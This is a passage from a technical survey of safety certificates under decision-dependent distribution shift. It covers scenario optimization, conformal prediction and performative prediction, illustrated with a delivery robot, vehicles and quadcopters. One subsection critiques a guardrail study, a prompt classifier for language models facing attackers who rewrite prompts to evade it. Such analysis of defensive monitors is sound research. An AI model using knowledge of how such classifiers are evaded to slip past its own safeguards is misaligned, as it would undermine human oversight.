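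(β/N) · Σ C(m, k) tᵐ⁻ᵏ = C(N, k) tᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over m = k, …, N−1.

For the control example, this lowers the bound from 3.9% to about 2.5%. Bounds that don't assume convexity are still looser than those that do. In the original robot problem, a single pedestrian determines the clearance, and the binomial formula certifies a failure rate of 1% at 95% confidence. From the same data, the 2024 bound certifies about 2.3% and the 2018 bound about 4.7%. With the badly chosen simulator, it typically takes more than forty pedestrians to determine the clearance, because those pedestrians must leave no gap much wider than the widest one in the full sample. The bound then exceeds 13%, which is valid but too loose to be of much use.

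Engineers can't recover the binomial formula just by showing that a few scenarios always determine the solution. Garatti and Campi construct a problem in which two scenarios always suffice. With N = 2, the binomial formula would put the chance of a failure rate above 90% at no more than 19%, but the true chance is 50%.

Bounds that depend on the solution also make it hard to plan how much data to collect. Assif P. K., Chatterjee and Banavar (2019) raise this objection in *Scenario approach for minmax optimization with emphasis on the nonconvex case* and derive advance estimates for a large class of non-convex problems. However, their estimates concern how close the sampled optimum is to the true worst-case optimum, not how often the solution fails.

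*Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct remedy for constraints of the form g(x) ≤ b(δ), where the decision and the randomness are in separate terms. Any decision that satisfies the sampled constraints fails no more often than the solution of a simple convex program, which is the tightest sampled limit on each component of g. The required sample size therefore depends on the number of components, and the designers can fix it in advance even if g is highly irregular. The robot's problem has this form with one component. If pedestrians stray r(x) meters further in response to a clearance of x, the constraint is x − r(x) ≥ ξ₀. Provided that the designers know r and that some clearance satisfies the constraint, they can certify a failure rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence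 by sampling 299 pedestrians, whatever the shape of r.

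## Second position: enlarge the certificate to cover a bounded shift

To rewrite the constraint, the robot's designers had to know how pedestrians respond to it. The second position requires only an upper limit on how far the deployed distribution can lie from the sampled one. The decision must then satisfy an ambiguous chance constraint:

the probability of f(x, δ) > 0 under Q is at most ε, for every distribution Q within distance ρ of P.

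In *Ambiguous Chance Constrained Problems and Robust Optimization*, Erdoğan and Iyengar (2006) showed how to approximate such a constraint with samples. They draw scenarios from P, as in an ordinary scenario program, but require the decision to be safe in each scenario and in every case close to it. They measure the gap between distributions by the Prohorov distance. Two distributions are within ρ of each other if one can pair their cases so that at most a fraction ρ of the pairs lie more than ρ apart.

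### Why a margin around each sample helps

Most of this position rests on such pairings. Suppose that every pedestrian from before deployment has a partner from after it, and let R be a distance that the designers choose. If the robot fails with the later pedestrian, then either the two strays differ by more than R, or the robot would fail for some stray within R of the earlier one. It follows that

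failure rate after deployment ≤ protected failure rate + share of pairs more than R apart.

The protected failure rate is the probability, under the sampled distribution, of drawing a case with a failure somewhere within R of it. The designers can certify this rate from their samples by setting the clearance to the largest observed stray plus R. A new pedestrian then has a failure within R only if that pedestrian strays further than everyone observed. The binomial formula already covers this event, so with 299 pedestrians the protected failure rate is at most 1% with 95% confidence, whatever R is.

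The second term depends on what the designers assume about the shift. With R = 0 and the best possible pairing, it equals the total variation distance, and the inequality becomes the earlier one for the robot without a margin. If the designers assume a Prohorov distance of at most 0.01, at most 1% of pedestrians stray more than a centimeter further than their partners did, so one extra centimeter of clearance gives a certified failure rate of 2%.

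### A limit on the average shift

*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) uses the Wasserstein distance instead, which is the average gap between paired cases under the pairing that makes this average smallest. If the distance is at most μ, then by Markov's inequality at most a fraction μ/R of the pairs can lie more than R apart, since a larger fraction would alone push the average above μ. The deployed failure rate is therefore at most the protected failure rate plus μ/R.

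For example, suppose μ is 1 millimeter and R is 10 centimeters. Then μ/R is 1%, and the certificate for the robot allows a failure rate of 2% instead of 1%. To get back to 1%, the designers could both watch 598 pedestrians, which lowers the protected rate to 0.5% at the same confidence, and use a margin of 20 centimeters, which lowers μ/R to 0.5%.

Without a margin, an average shift of only one millimeter can greatly increase the failure rate. Suppose that strays are uniform between 0 and 1 meter and the clearance is 299/300 of a meter. An opponent who moves only the people just inside the clearance can raise the failure rate from 0.33% to 4.8% with that average shift. With the ten-centimeter margin, each person has to move about ten centimeters to cause a failure, so the same average shift can raise the rate to only 0.98%. The inequality gives 1.33% for this clearance, which is not far above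 the worst case.

In this example the opponent chose the shift after seeing the clearance. The theorem allows this because, as Campi and colleagues point out, the bound holds for all distributions within μ at once. It therefore also covers a performative shift, as long as no decision the optimizer might choose can move the distribution further than μ.

Most problems have more than one variable, and protecting every sample completely may be too expensive or too hard to compute. Campi and colleagues let the optimizer violate some scenarios at a penalty and protect each scenario against only a finite number of nearby points. After solving the problem, they count the scenarios that have a failure within R or that lie exactly on the edge of the constraint at one of the chosen points. They call this count the adversarial complexity, and the certified bound on the protected failure rate rises with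 it. The bound applies to the whole region around each scenario, even though the optimizer used only a few points from it. It also applies to a decision computed with no protection. A larger R reduces μ/R but usually increases the count, so the designers can try several values of R and keep the best. If they try h values, they must multiply β by h.

The same paper tests how loose the bound is. The decision is the smallest convex region that contains 500 random points in a disk of radius one, and it fails when a new point falls outside. With μ = 0.001 and 99.9% confidence, the best of 30 values of R gives a bound of 20.9%. The researchers then built shifted distributions that used all of μ. Moving points near the edge of the disk out to the edge gave a true failure rate of 7.2%. Moving only the points just inside the region to just outside it gave 11.8%. With 2,000 points and μ = 0.0001, the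 bound was 6.6% and the more harmful shift gave 3.7%. In both cases the bound was less than twice the failure rate under the more harmful shift, which is good for a bound that assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. But a certified failure rate of 20.9% is too high for most safety purposes.

A second test uses real data from NASA flights that repeatedly put a small model of an airliner into a stall. Campi and colleagues used 1,350 data points from 12 flights to fit a band intended to contain the lift measured at each moment. Flights vary a lot, so they protected each point against changes within a region sized from studies of that variation. The protected band was 18% wider than an ordinary one, but the upper bound on the protected failure rate was 2.9% instead of 12%. On four further flights, 0.34% of the measurements fell outside the protected band and 1.92% fell outside the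 ordinary one.

*Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (Pantazis, Mignoni and colleagues, 2025) applies the μ/R bound to a parking lot that rents out the batteries of parked electric cars as storage. The operator doesn't know how much energy will leave with departing cars or how much capacity will remain. In simulations with μ = 0.001, the protected schedule failed less often than its certified rate, while an ordinary schedule based on 2,000 samples failed more often than that same rate. These failure rates are averages over 40 shifted distributions that were not chosen to be harmful, so this test is milder than the one with the disk.

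Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, use 1,000 recorded trajectories to estimate which states a system can reach over 25 steps. They then drew 3,000 test trajectories from a slightly different distribution (μ = 0.0243), and the share that left the estimated sets stayed below the bound. They warn that the bound's second term can become large when the distributions differ substantially, unless the user adjusts R. Even with their small shift, an R of 0.5 would add almost five percentage points to the certified failure rate.

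None of these tests included a shift caused by the decision itself. The theorem covers that case, but the experiments provide little evidence of how large a μ it would require.

### A limit on how far anyone moves

In the robot example, with κ = 0.2 and a clearance of 1.25 meters, every pedestrian strays 25 centimeters further than before, so μ is 0.25. To keep μ/R at 1%, the designers would need a margin of 25 meters. The bound is this loose because Markov's inequality also covers cases where a few people move very far while the rest stay put. Here everyone moves by the same amount, so a margin of 25 centimeters covers them all and the second term is zero.

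A limit on how far each person moves is much more useful than a limit on the average, but it is a stronger assumption. In the robot's case the limit depends on the clearance, because a wider clearance makes people stray further. Suppose the designers believe that κ is at most k. They need a clearance x that exceeds the largest observed ξ₀ by kx, so they divide that value by 1−k. This is the formula from the first position with k in place of the true κ. Pedestrians can respond with different strengths, as long as no one's κ exceeds k.

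If the designers choose k = 0.3 and the true κ is 0.2, the clearance is about 1.42 meters. No pedestrian strays more than 1.285 meters from a robot with that clearance, so it never fails, but 1.246 meters would have been enough to meet the target, and the extra clearance slows deliveries somewhat. If they choose k = 0.1, they repeat the earlier mistake of assuming too weak a response, and the certificate is false because the robot fails about 11% of the time.

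### Correcting for one policy change at a time

With a fixed limit, the robot keeps an unnecessarily wide clearance for as long as it operates. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) reduces the extra clearance by applying the limit only to the change from one policy to the next. The method uses conformal prediction and works in episodes. At the start of each one, a planner chooses a sequence of commands for a vehicle. A fixed predictor forecasts the path of a nearby pedestrian, and the plan must be safe for every path that stays within a radius r of the forecast.

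The vehicle then carries out the plan n times. For each run, the method records the greatest distance between the forecast and the pedestrian's actual path. From these distances it computes a radius q that, with confidence 1−β, contains at least a share 1−ε of the paths under the current plan. To get that confidence, it replaces ε with

ε − √(ln(1/β) / 2n).

With ε = 10%, β = 5% and 1,000 runs, q is the 939th smallest distance instead of the 900th.

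This q is valid only for the plan that was in force during those runs. To extend it to the next plan, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues pair each pedestrian's path with the path that the same pedestrian, with the same intentions, would take under the new plan. They assume that small changes in the vehicle's motion cause at most proportionally small changes in the pedestrian's. Then there is a sensitivity constant, written L here, such that the two paths never differ by more than

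M = L × (largest change in any command).

A radius of q + M is therefore safe for the new plan. Here M is the margin R from the earlier inequality, and no pair lies more than R apart.

The constant comes from following a change in the commands through T time steps:

L = (aA + b)(1 + c + c² + … + cᵀ⁻¹).

A is the most that a one-unit change in the commands can move the vehicle. a, b and c limit how strongly the vehicle's position, its command and the pedestrian's own position affect the pedestrian's next position. If c is greater than 1, L grows exponentially with T. In the car study described below, a direct calculation gives A = 5, a = 0.076, b = 0 and c = 1.076, if the car and the pedestrian stay at least 0.8 apart. Over 50 steps, L is about 190, so changing the car's speed by 0.01 would add 1.9 to the required radius. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can be far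 too conservative, and suggest estimating the constant from trial runs, though this lowers the confidence somewhat.

Choosing the new radius is also circular, because the radius depends on M, M depends on the new plan, and the planner needs the radius to produce that plan. The paper offers two solutions. The first, the implicit update, searches for the smallest radius r′ that is at least q plus the M that results from planning with r′. It has to solve the planning problem again for each candidate radius, which can be slow.

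The closed-form update needs one more assumption, that changing the radius by one unit changes the commands by at most a fixed amount. Multiplying this amount by L gives the gain κ, which limits how far the pedestrian's path can move for each unit of change in the radius. For the delivery robot, the radius is the clearance itself, and κ is the strength of the pedestrians' response. The condition on the new radius becomes r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|, and its smallest solution is

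r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ) if q ≤ r,

r′ = (q − κr)/(1 − κ) if q > r.

In the first case, the runs show that the current radius is larger than necessary. The update moves it only part of the way toward q, in case the new plan makes the pedestrian less predictable. In the second case, the radius is too small, and the update moves it past q because enlarging the radius may itself provoke a response. As with the robot's clearance, κ must be below 1, because otherwise there may be no radius large enough.

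Each update is safe on its own, whether or not the radius converges. The paper proves convergence to a fixed point only for κ below 1/3. Apart from sampling error, each update multiplies the distance from the fixed point by at most 2κ/(1−κ), which is less than 1 only under that condition. This factor comes from updates that widen the radius. For updates that shrink it, the factor is 2κ/(1+κ), which is below 1 whenever κ is, so the condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary.

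Overestimating κ does much less harm with this method than with a fixed margin. Suppose the delivery robot starts with a clearance of 2 meters, and its designers again assume κ is 0.3 when the true value is 0.2. If the largest ξ₀ in every batch is 0.997 meters, the clearance falls to 1.54 meters after the first update, then to 1.36 and 1.29, and it approaches 1.246 meters, the value the designers would reach if they knew κ. M shrinks to zero as the policy stops changing, so an overestimate only slows the approach. The fixed margin would have left the clearance at 1.42 meters.

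The method needs a first policy that is already safe. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest starting with a radius large enough for any permitted policy, but choosing that radius also requires some knowledge of how people respond. If κ were 0.6, pedestrians would stray up to 2.2 meters from a robot with a clearance of 2 meters, and the robot would fail in 20% of encounters during its first episode. A narrow pavement may not have room for any safe first policy.

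### Two simulations

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested their method in two simulations, both with a target of 90%. In the first, a car drives toward a goal while a pedestrian walks nearby. The pedestrian moves away from the car, and more quickly the closer it comes, but the predictor deliberately ignores this reaction. The car must stay at least 0.8 from the pedestrian. There were 1,000 runs per episode, and the researchers compared five rules:

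| Rule | New data each episode? | Corrects for policy changes? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit update | Yes | Yes | Coverage held; radius settled near 0.78 |
| Closed-form update | Yes | Yes | Coverage held; radius settled near 0.78 |
| Recalibration only | Yes | No | Coverage of paths fell to near zero in early episodes, then recovered |
| One calibration, with correction | No | Yes | Coverage of paths fell to near zero; radius about 0.54 |
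| One calibration without the car's influence | No | No | Coverage of paths fell to near zero; radius about 0.54 |

The results show that the method needs both the new data and the correction. A car that starts with a very wide radius stays far from the pedestrian, whose path then closely matches the forecast. Recalibrating on that data without the correction makes the next radius small, so the car drives much closer and the pedestrian leaves the forecast path. Later, the plans change less from one episode to the next, and recalibration alone works again.

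However, coverage here is the share of pedestrians whose paths stayed within the radius around the forecast, so near-zero coverage doesn't mean that the car nearly always came too close. In this simulation the pedestrian always moves away from the car, so a path that leaves the radius may well take the pedestrian further from danger. The same prediction error could cause collisions in an environment where people step toward the vehicle. The delivery robot also differs because its pedestrians stray less when the clearance shrinks, so reducing the clearance would be safe even without the correction.

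In the second simulation, a quadcopter flies to a goal among five others that run learned navigation policies. The closed-form update reduced the radius from 8 meters to about 1 meter within five updates. The quadcopter made better progress toward its goal, and coverage stayed above 90%. But all four rules, including the two that calibrate only once, kept the quadcopter safe in every test run. The researchers explain that the other quadcopters had learned to fly among neighbors that avoid collisions, so a change in one quadcopter's policy hardly affected them. The simulation therefore shows that the method can shrink a cautious radius, but it is a weak test of the correction.

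It also used κ = 0.6, which is low enough for the closed-form update but too high for the convergence theorem, whose factor is then 3. The radius still settled, which is consistent with the factor of 0.75 for updates that shrink the radius.

The guarantee for the five neighbors has a weakness too. The researchers computed a separate 90% radius for each neighbor and used the largest. Each neighbor stays within this radius at least 90% of the time, but the five could leave it on different occasions, so in the worst case all five are inside it together only 50% of the time. The measured coverage was much better, but the calibration does not guarantee it.

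### Confidence over many episodes

Each episode relies on a new sample, and in the car study the chance that an unlucky sample gives a false certificate is up to β = 0.05. The convergence theorem adds these chances across episodes. Over 20 episodes they sum to 1, so the theorem's lower bound on the probability that its guarantee holds for the whole series is zero. Because each episode uses fresh runs, the designers could multiply the individual confidences instead, but this only guarantees a probability of at least 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, that all 20 certificates are true.

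This is fairly easy to fix when there are enough runs. If the designers set β to 0.0025 per episode, the chances sum to 5%. With 1,000 runs, q then becomes the 955th smallest distance instead of the 939th. The formula needs at least 300 runs to give a valid radius at this confidence, and the quadcopter study used 200 per episode. The designers would also have to choose the number of episodes in advance, or make β smaller in each successive episode so that the total stays bounded.

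### Teams of robots

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the method to teams of robots that react to one another. The errors of robots on the same mission depend on each other, so five robots on 100 missions do not provide 500 independent samples. Cherenson and Panagou therefore combine the errors within each mission into one score and treat the missions as the independent samples. The score is the fourth-smallest of the five errors if at least four robots must stay within their error margin, and the largest if all five must. Using the largest error in the quadcopter study would give a guarantee for all five neighbors at once.

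They also choose the threshold with the exact binomial formula, which gives a smaller margin from the same data than the formula of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues. For 1,000 missions, a 90% target and 95% confidence, the threshold is roughly the 916th smallest score instead of the 939th.

Different classes of robot, such as ground vehicles and drones, can have different margins. A change in one class's margin can alter the behavior of the others, so the update has to choose all the margins together. Each class's new margin must be at least its measured threshold plus the class's own sensitivity constant times the size of the overall change in the margins. Among the combinations that meet this requirement, the method favors small margins and small changes. The robots compute the thresholds by exchanging messages with their neighbors, without a central computer. They can stop after a limited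 number of rounds, because the method then uses an upper bound on each threshold.

Sometimes no combination of margins satisfies all the conditions, for example when the classes affect one another too strongly. The robots then return to their initial cautious margins, which Cherenson and Panagou assume remain safe in every later round. The team therefore needs a starting policy that stays safe for as long as the team operates, and valid sensitivity constants before each update.

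## Third position: resample under each new policy until the answer stops changing

So far, the robot's designers have needed to know how strongly pedestrians respond, or at least a limit on the response. Researchers who take the third position try to do without either. They deploy each new policy, draw fresh scenarios under it and solve the scenario program again. At a fixed point, where solving again gives the same policy, the certificate applies to the distribution that the policy creates.

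### The robot's first four deployments

Suppose κ is 0.2 and the designers watch 299 new pedestrians in each round, starting from a clearance of zero. While the robot keeps a clearance of x, the largest stray they see averages 0.997 + κx meters, and that becomes the next clearance. The failure rate in the t-th deployment then averages

1/300 + (299/300)·κᵗ.

| Deployment | Average clearance | Failure rate under the previous clearance's strays | Failure rate in use |
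|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.997 m | 0.33% | 20.3% |
| 2 | 1.196 m | 0.33% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 1.236 m | 0.33% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 1.244 m | 0.33% | 0.5% |
| Limit | 1.246 m | 0.33% | 0.33% |

The designers hold a 1% certificate in every round, but the first three deployments fail more often than that. The procedure corrects itself without an estimate of κ, but it does so by learning from failures. With 299 pedestrians per deployment, the first four deployments cause about 78 failures, while a robot that started with the final clearance would cause about four over the same period.

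The extra failures over all rounds total about 298κ/(1−κ) on average. This is about 75 for κ = 0.2 and nearly 2,700 for κ = 0.9, where the robot also needs 48 deployments to bring its failure rate below 1%. Watching more pedestrians before each update increases the total, because the robot keeps a bad clearance for longer. If κ is 1 or more, the clearance grows in every round and the robot fails in every encounter.

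Early rounds can also break the promise when people respond helpfully. Suppose κ is −0.2, so that pedestrians step back further when the robot keeps a larger clearance. The first clearance, 0.997 meters, never fails. But the designers then collect strays from people who are stepping back and shrink the clearance to 0.797 meters. People step back less at this clearance, and the robot fails 4.3% of the time. With κ = −1, the clearance alternates indefinitely between about one meter and almost zero, although a constant half meter would never fail.

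### Stable and optimal decisions

The theory behind this procedure comes from machine learning. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictive models that change what they predict. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a model performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that the first model creates. Retraining a stable model on its own data returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest average loss when each model is judged on the data it would create.

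They illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. If the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%, the stable forecast is 75%, and the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal forecast is 83.3%, although the coin then lands heads only 76.7% of the time. This forecast is less accurate, but it makes the coin easier to predict by pushing it further from even odds, so the average squared error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833.

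For the robot, the stable policy is also optimal: the fixed point, 0.99/0.8 or 1.2375 meters, is the smallest clearance that fails at most 1% of the time on the distribution it creates. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that stable and optimal policies can be far apart in general. Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance, but the bound is small only if the response is weak or the loss is strongly curved. The distance matters less for a safety certificate than for a forecast, because a stable policy that performs worse than it could still satisfies the constraint on its own distribution.

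### When the iteration converges

Perdomo and colleagues give a condition under which retraining converges. Let L be the most that the distribution can move, in Wasserstein distance, when the model's parameters change by one unit. Let b limit how fast the gradient of the loss changes with the data and the parameters, and let c be the minimum curvature of the loss. Retraining two different models then brings them closer together by at least the factor

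ρ = L·b/c.

If ρ is below 1, retraining is a contraction: each round multiplies the distance to a single stable model by at most ρ. Retraining comes within a distance r of that model after at most about ln(initial distance/r)/(1−ρ) rounds. Changing the robot's current clearance by one meter changes its next clearance by κ meters, so the robot's update is a contraction when κ lies between −1 and 1.

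None of the assumptions can simply be dropped. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable forecast exists. Farina and Perdomo (2026) argue in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that such jumps are common, and they call the usual assumption that predictions influence outcomes weakly and smoothly "patently false in practice". For example, if doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a cutoff, a tiny change in the prediction can change the treatment and with it the outcome.

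When the response is stronger, a better algorithm may not help either. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that even when ρ is only slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable point can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Computer scientists doubt that an efficient algorithm exists for that problem. But this is a worst-case result for decisions with many variables. In the robot example with κ = −1, the designers could find the half-meter clearance by averaging the old clearance with the new one.

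Another option is to randomize. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a random mixture of the models produced by retraining can be stable without any assumption about the response. Farina and Perdomo reduce the deployments needed to roughly d·ln(1/r) for d parameters and accuracy r. This reduction matters because deploying a new rule often costs much more than collecting data under an old one, as Drusvyatskiy and Xiao note in *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions* (2020). However, these mixtures require a convex loss. A broken constraint is a yes-or-no event, which is not convex in the decision, so the result does not carry over to violation probabilities.

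*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves that suitably regularized retraining can converge however strong the model's influence is, provided the data contain a nonzero signal that the model does not disturb. But it converges to the direction of that signal, and a robot's designers also need to know the size of the clearance.

### Performative scenario optimization

Zhu and Han bring this approach to scenario programs. Suppose decision x is in use, and let V_x(y) be the probability that decision y fails on the distribution x creates. A decision y is feasible if V_x(y) ≤ ε, and the best response to x is the feasible y with the lowest objective value. A performative solution is a decision that is a best response to itself. It therefore fails with probability at most ε on the distribution it creates, and no other decision that is feasible on that distribution has a lower objective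 value.

Zhu and Han use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to argue that such a solution exists. The theorem applies to a map that assigns a set of points to each point of a compact convex set, and it guarantees a fixed point if the map's graph is closed and every assigned set is nonempty and convex. Zhu and Han argue for the other conditions but do not show that the set of best responses is convex. This set may not be convex even if every scenario's constraint is, because the decisions that are safe in 99% of scenarios can form separate pieces.

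Closing this gap requires further assumptions. Suppose a robot chooses its position across a pavement, from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right. In 98% of encounters every position is safe. In the other 2% someone blocks either the left three quarters or the right three quarters, and tends to pick the side that the robot uses. If the robot's position is x, the left side is blocked in (1.5−x)% of encounters and the right side in (0.5+x)%. A robot on the left sees fewer blockages on the right and should move there, but blockages then become more common on the right. In the middle, either blockage stops the robot, so it fails in 2% of encounters. Every position fails at least 1.25% of the time on the distribution it creates, so no performative solution exists at ε = 1%. Randomizing the position doesn't help. If the edges of the blocked areas vary slightly, the example satisfies every assumption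 stated in the existence theorem.

The convergence result needs stronger assumptions, but not Kakutani's theorem. The cost must be strongly convex and the best response unique. One decision must also stay safe, with some margin, whichever decision is in use. This requirement rules out the pavement example. Finally, the violation probability of any fixed decision may change by at most L_P per unit change in the decision in use. Zhu and Han conclude that changing x by one unit changes the best response by at most a constant K. If K is below 1, repeated best responses converge to the only performative solution.

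For the robot, K is |κ|. In other problems the designers would have to find K themselves, because the printed proof does not establish that it is finite. The proof bounds the difference in cost between two best responses by a multiple of the change in x. Strong convexity then bounds the square of the distance between the responses, so the distance could shrink only as fast as the square root of the change in x, which is too slow for a contraction near a fixed point.

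The algorithm replaces exact best responses with scenario programs. In round t it draws N_t scenarios under the current decision, finds the decision that minimizes the objective while satisfying all of them, and deploys it. Zhu and Han state that the decisions converge with probability one if N_t grows in proportion to d + ln t. The original theory of retraining needs far more samples, because the number per round grows exponentially with the number of quantities in each data point. However, the proof by Zhu and Han assumes that the scenario solution approaches the exact best response as N grows.

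In the running example, the sampled best response does not approach the exact one as N grows. With no clearance in force, the exact best response at ε = 1% is 0.99 meters, which 1% of strays exceed. But the algorithm requires every sampled stray to fit, and the largest of N strays approaches 1 meter, one centimeter more than the exact answer. The scenario theorem doesn't rule this out, since it guarantees that the solution is safe enough but not that it is close to the smallest safe clearance. As N grows, the iteration therefore approaches the worst-case clearance of 1/0.8, or 1.25 meters, rather than the 1.2375 meters that exact best responses would give.

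This error is small and on the safe side. But if strays were normally distributed, the largest would keep growing with N, so the clearance would never settle. The designers could fix this by discarding the largest strays, in a proportion that approaches ε as N grows. The clearance would then approach the 99th percentile, as a conformal threshold does.

With a fixed sample size, resampling does not converge exactly. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) makes this point about ordinary retraining, which may fail to reach the stable model even after infinitely many rounds.

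The robot's clearance keeps fluctuating, as that paper predicts. It varies around 1.246 meters with a standard deviation of about 3 millimeters. The fluctuation does little harm here because, after the early rounds, a given clearance has about a 3% chance of failing more than 1% of the time, which is within the 5% the certificate allows.

### The certificate lags one deployment behind

The finite-sample theorem in Zhu and Han is the binomial formula applied to V_x(y), the failure rate of the new decision y on the distribution created by the old decision x. Their constant L_P supplies the missing step. It limits how much the failure rate of any fixed decision changes when the decision in use changes, so it also covers the change from x to y:

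V_y(y) ≤ V_x(y) + L_P · (distance between x and y).

With confidence 1−β, the new decision therefore fails with probability at most ε plus L_P times the size of the step. For the robot, L_P is 0.2 per meter. The first step is 0.997 meters, which raises the certified failure rate from 1% to 20.9%. The third step is 4 centimeters, which raises the rate from 1% to 1.8%.

The correction shrinks to zero as the iteration converges, but the designers must know L_P to calculate it, and this position was meant to avoid requiring that kind of knowledge. If they do know L_P, they can correct each policy before deploying it, as in the second position. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) likewise aims to control the risk while a deployed threshold shifts the data.

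Designers who don't know L_P can stop updating and test the clearance they have. New pedestrians then come from the distribution this clearance creates, and an ordinary binomial test applies. If none of 299 pedestrians produces a failure, the failure rate is at most 1% with 95% confidence. A clearance that fails 0.33% of the time would pass this test only 37% of the time, so a larger test is more practical. With 1,050 pedestrians and up to five failures allowed, the same clearance would pass about 86% of the time at the same confidence level. This certificate applies to the distribution the policy creates, but the designers get it only after exposing people to the policy.

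### The guardrail example

Zhu and Han test their algorithm on a guardrail for language models, a linear classifier that scores numerical representations of prompts. The classifier should separate malicious from benign prompts by a margin of at least one. In their model, the attacker's penalty for rewriting a prompt grows with the rewrite's distance from the original.

In the model as printed, however, the attackers maximize the same margin that the guardrail needs. Their best move increases it by an amount that grows with the classifier's weights, so rewritten prompts are easier to block than the originals. Modeling evasion would require reversing the sign of that move. A guardrail that raised its weights to restore the margin would then also cause larger rewrites, much as a wider clearance makes pedestrians stray further. The published results are plots of the classifier, its convergence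 and the growing sample size. They don't report rates of missed attacks or violated constraints, so they are evidence that the iteration converges, but not that the guardrail is safe against attackers who adapt.

### Vehicles that recalibrate against one another

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, apply the same idea to vehicles that must avoid each other. Each vehicle forecasts the others' paths and repeatedly plans a few steps ahead. Conformal thresholds, computed from past forecast errors, set how far each vehicle must stay from the others' predicted positions. In each round, the vehicles drive with the current thresholds, and the method computes new ones from the resulting paths. It then moves the thresholds most of the way to the new values rather than all the way, because smaller steps reduce oscillation.

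The convergence condition is again a contraction. The constant L_MPC bounds how far the distribution of paths moves when the thresholds change, and L_CP bounds how far the thresholds move when that distribution changes. If their product is below 1, the iteration converges to a single distribution. The safety guarantee applies only at that limit, not in the rounds before it.

Binny and Dixit suggest that L_CP is at most 1 under mild assumptions. That is true if all errors shift by the same amount, but they measure the shift by the Wasserstein distance, which averages over all errors. Suppose errors are uniform between 0 and 1 meter and the threshold is the 90th percentile. Moving the 1% of errors just below the threshold to one centimeter above it raises the threshold by one centimeter, while the average error changes by only 0.15 millimeters. L_CP would have to be at least 67 to cover this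 case.

In the simulations, two or three vehicles start on a circle and cross to the other side. With three vehicles, all of them use thresholds, and the true position should fall outside the predicted region at most 10% of the time. The version that also retrains the forecasting model in each round gave these results:

| Round | Positions outside the region | Collisions | Successful trips |
|---|---|---|---|
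| 1 | 71.3% | 5.8% | 88.0% |
| 2 | 26.8% | 0.3% | 91.0% |
| 3 | 12.3% | 0% | 96.5% |
| 4 | 7.1% | 0% | 97.0% |

As with the robot, the first three rounds miss the target. Collisions are much rarer than forecast errors.

The paper reports an improvement in success rates of up to 9.6%. This matches the relative increase for three vehicles, from 88.5% after a single calibration to 97.0%, a gain of 8.5 percentage points. Retraining the forecasts seems to account for most of that gain. Recalibrating the thresholds without retraining gave a success rate of 87.5%, slightly below the single calibration, although it reduced the share of positions outside the region from 40.4% to 11.0%. With two vehicles, recalibration alone raised the success rate from 90.5% to 96.5%.

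The two-vehicle simulation also resembles the robot whose pedestrians step back. Without retraining, the first thresholds were so wide that only 0.2% of positions fell outside the region, and no vehicles collided. Calibrating the next round on this cautious driving produced tighter thresholds. Collisions rose to 6.5%, and 16.6% of positions fell outside the region, against a target of 15%. By the fourth round, collisions had fallen to 0.5%.

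### When to stop

The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining reaches the stable point only in the limit, so in practice people stop once the updates are small enough. But a small update is weak evidence of a fixed point. In the three-vehicle simulation without retraining, the thresholds met the stopping rule after four rounds but began to change again when Binny and Dixit ran the procedure longer. They conclude that this fixed point is unstable.

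Even near a stable fixed point, if the robot's designers stop when the last step is less than 10 centimeters, the correction term can still add two percentage points to the certified failure rate. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) prove a similar result for prediction sets in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*. Suppose L is the most that the distribution can change, in total variation distance, per unit of change in the predictor. If the designers stop at a distance r from the stable predictor and calibrate on new data, coverage at the stable distribution falls short by at most L·r. In this model, people react to the predictor but not to the size of the prediction set around it. The robot's case is harder because the threshold is the clearance that people react to.

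They also show that stronger feedback requires more data. To keep the shortfall in coverage at a given level, the sample size must grow in proportion to 1/(1−L)², because a small error in measuring the environment grows by a factor of 1/(1−L) by the time the feedback has settled. This requires about four times as much data at L = 0.5 as at L = 0, and a hundred times as much at L = 0.9. A simulation with L between 0 and 0.7 fitted this rule well.

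For L of 1 or more, no method can guarantee both coverage and informative prediction sets in every such environment. The proof compares two environments with a yes-or-no outcome. In one, the true probability of "yes" is always slightly above the forecast, and in the other it is always slightly below. Retraining pushes the forecast up to almost 1 in the first environment and down to almost 0 in the second. The correct final prediction is "yes" in the first and "no" in the second, but at any given forecast the two environments look nearly identical, so a limited sample isn't enough to distinguish them. Both guarantees may still be possible in some environments with strong feedback, but designers would need to know something more about theirs.

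Mahrous and Di Pietro also ran a test on real credit data, simulating applicants who adjust their features to suit the model. As the adjustments grew, the coverage of prediction intervals calibrated on the original data fell well below the 90% target. Retraining with new calibration data kept coverage close to 90%, but the intervals were wider.

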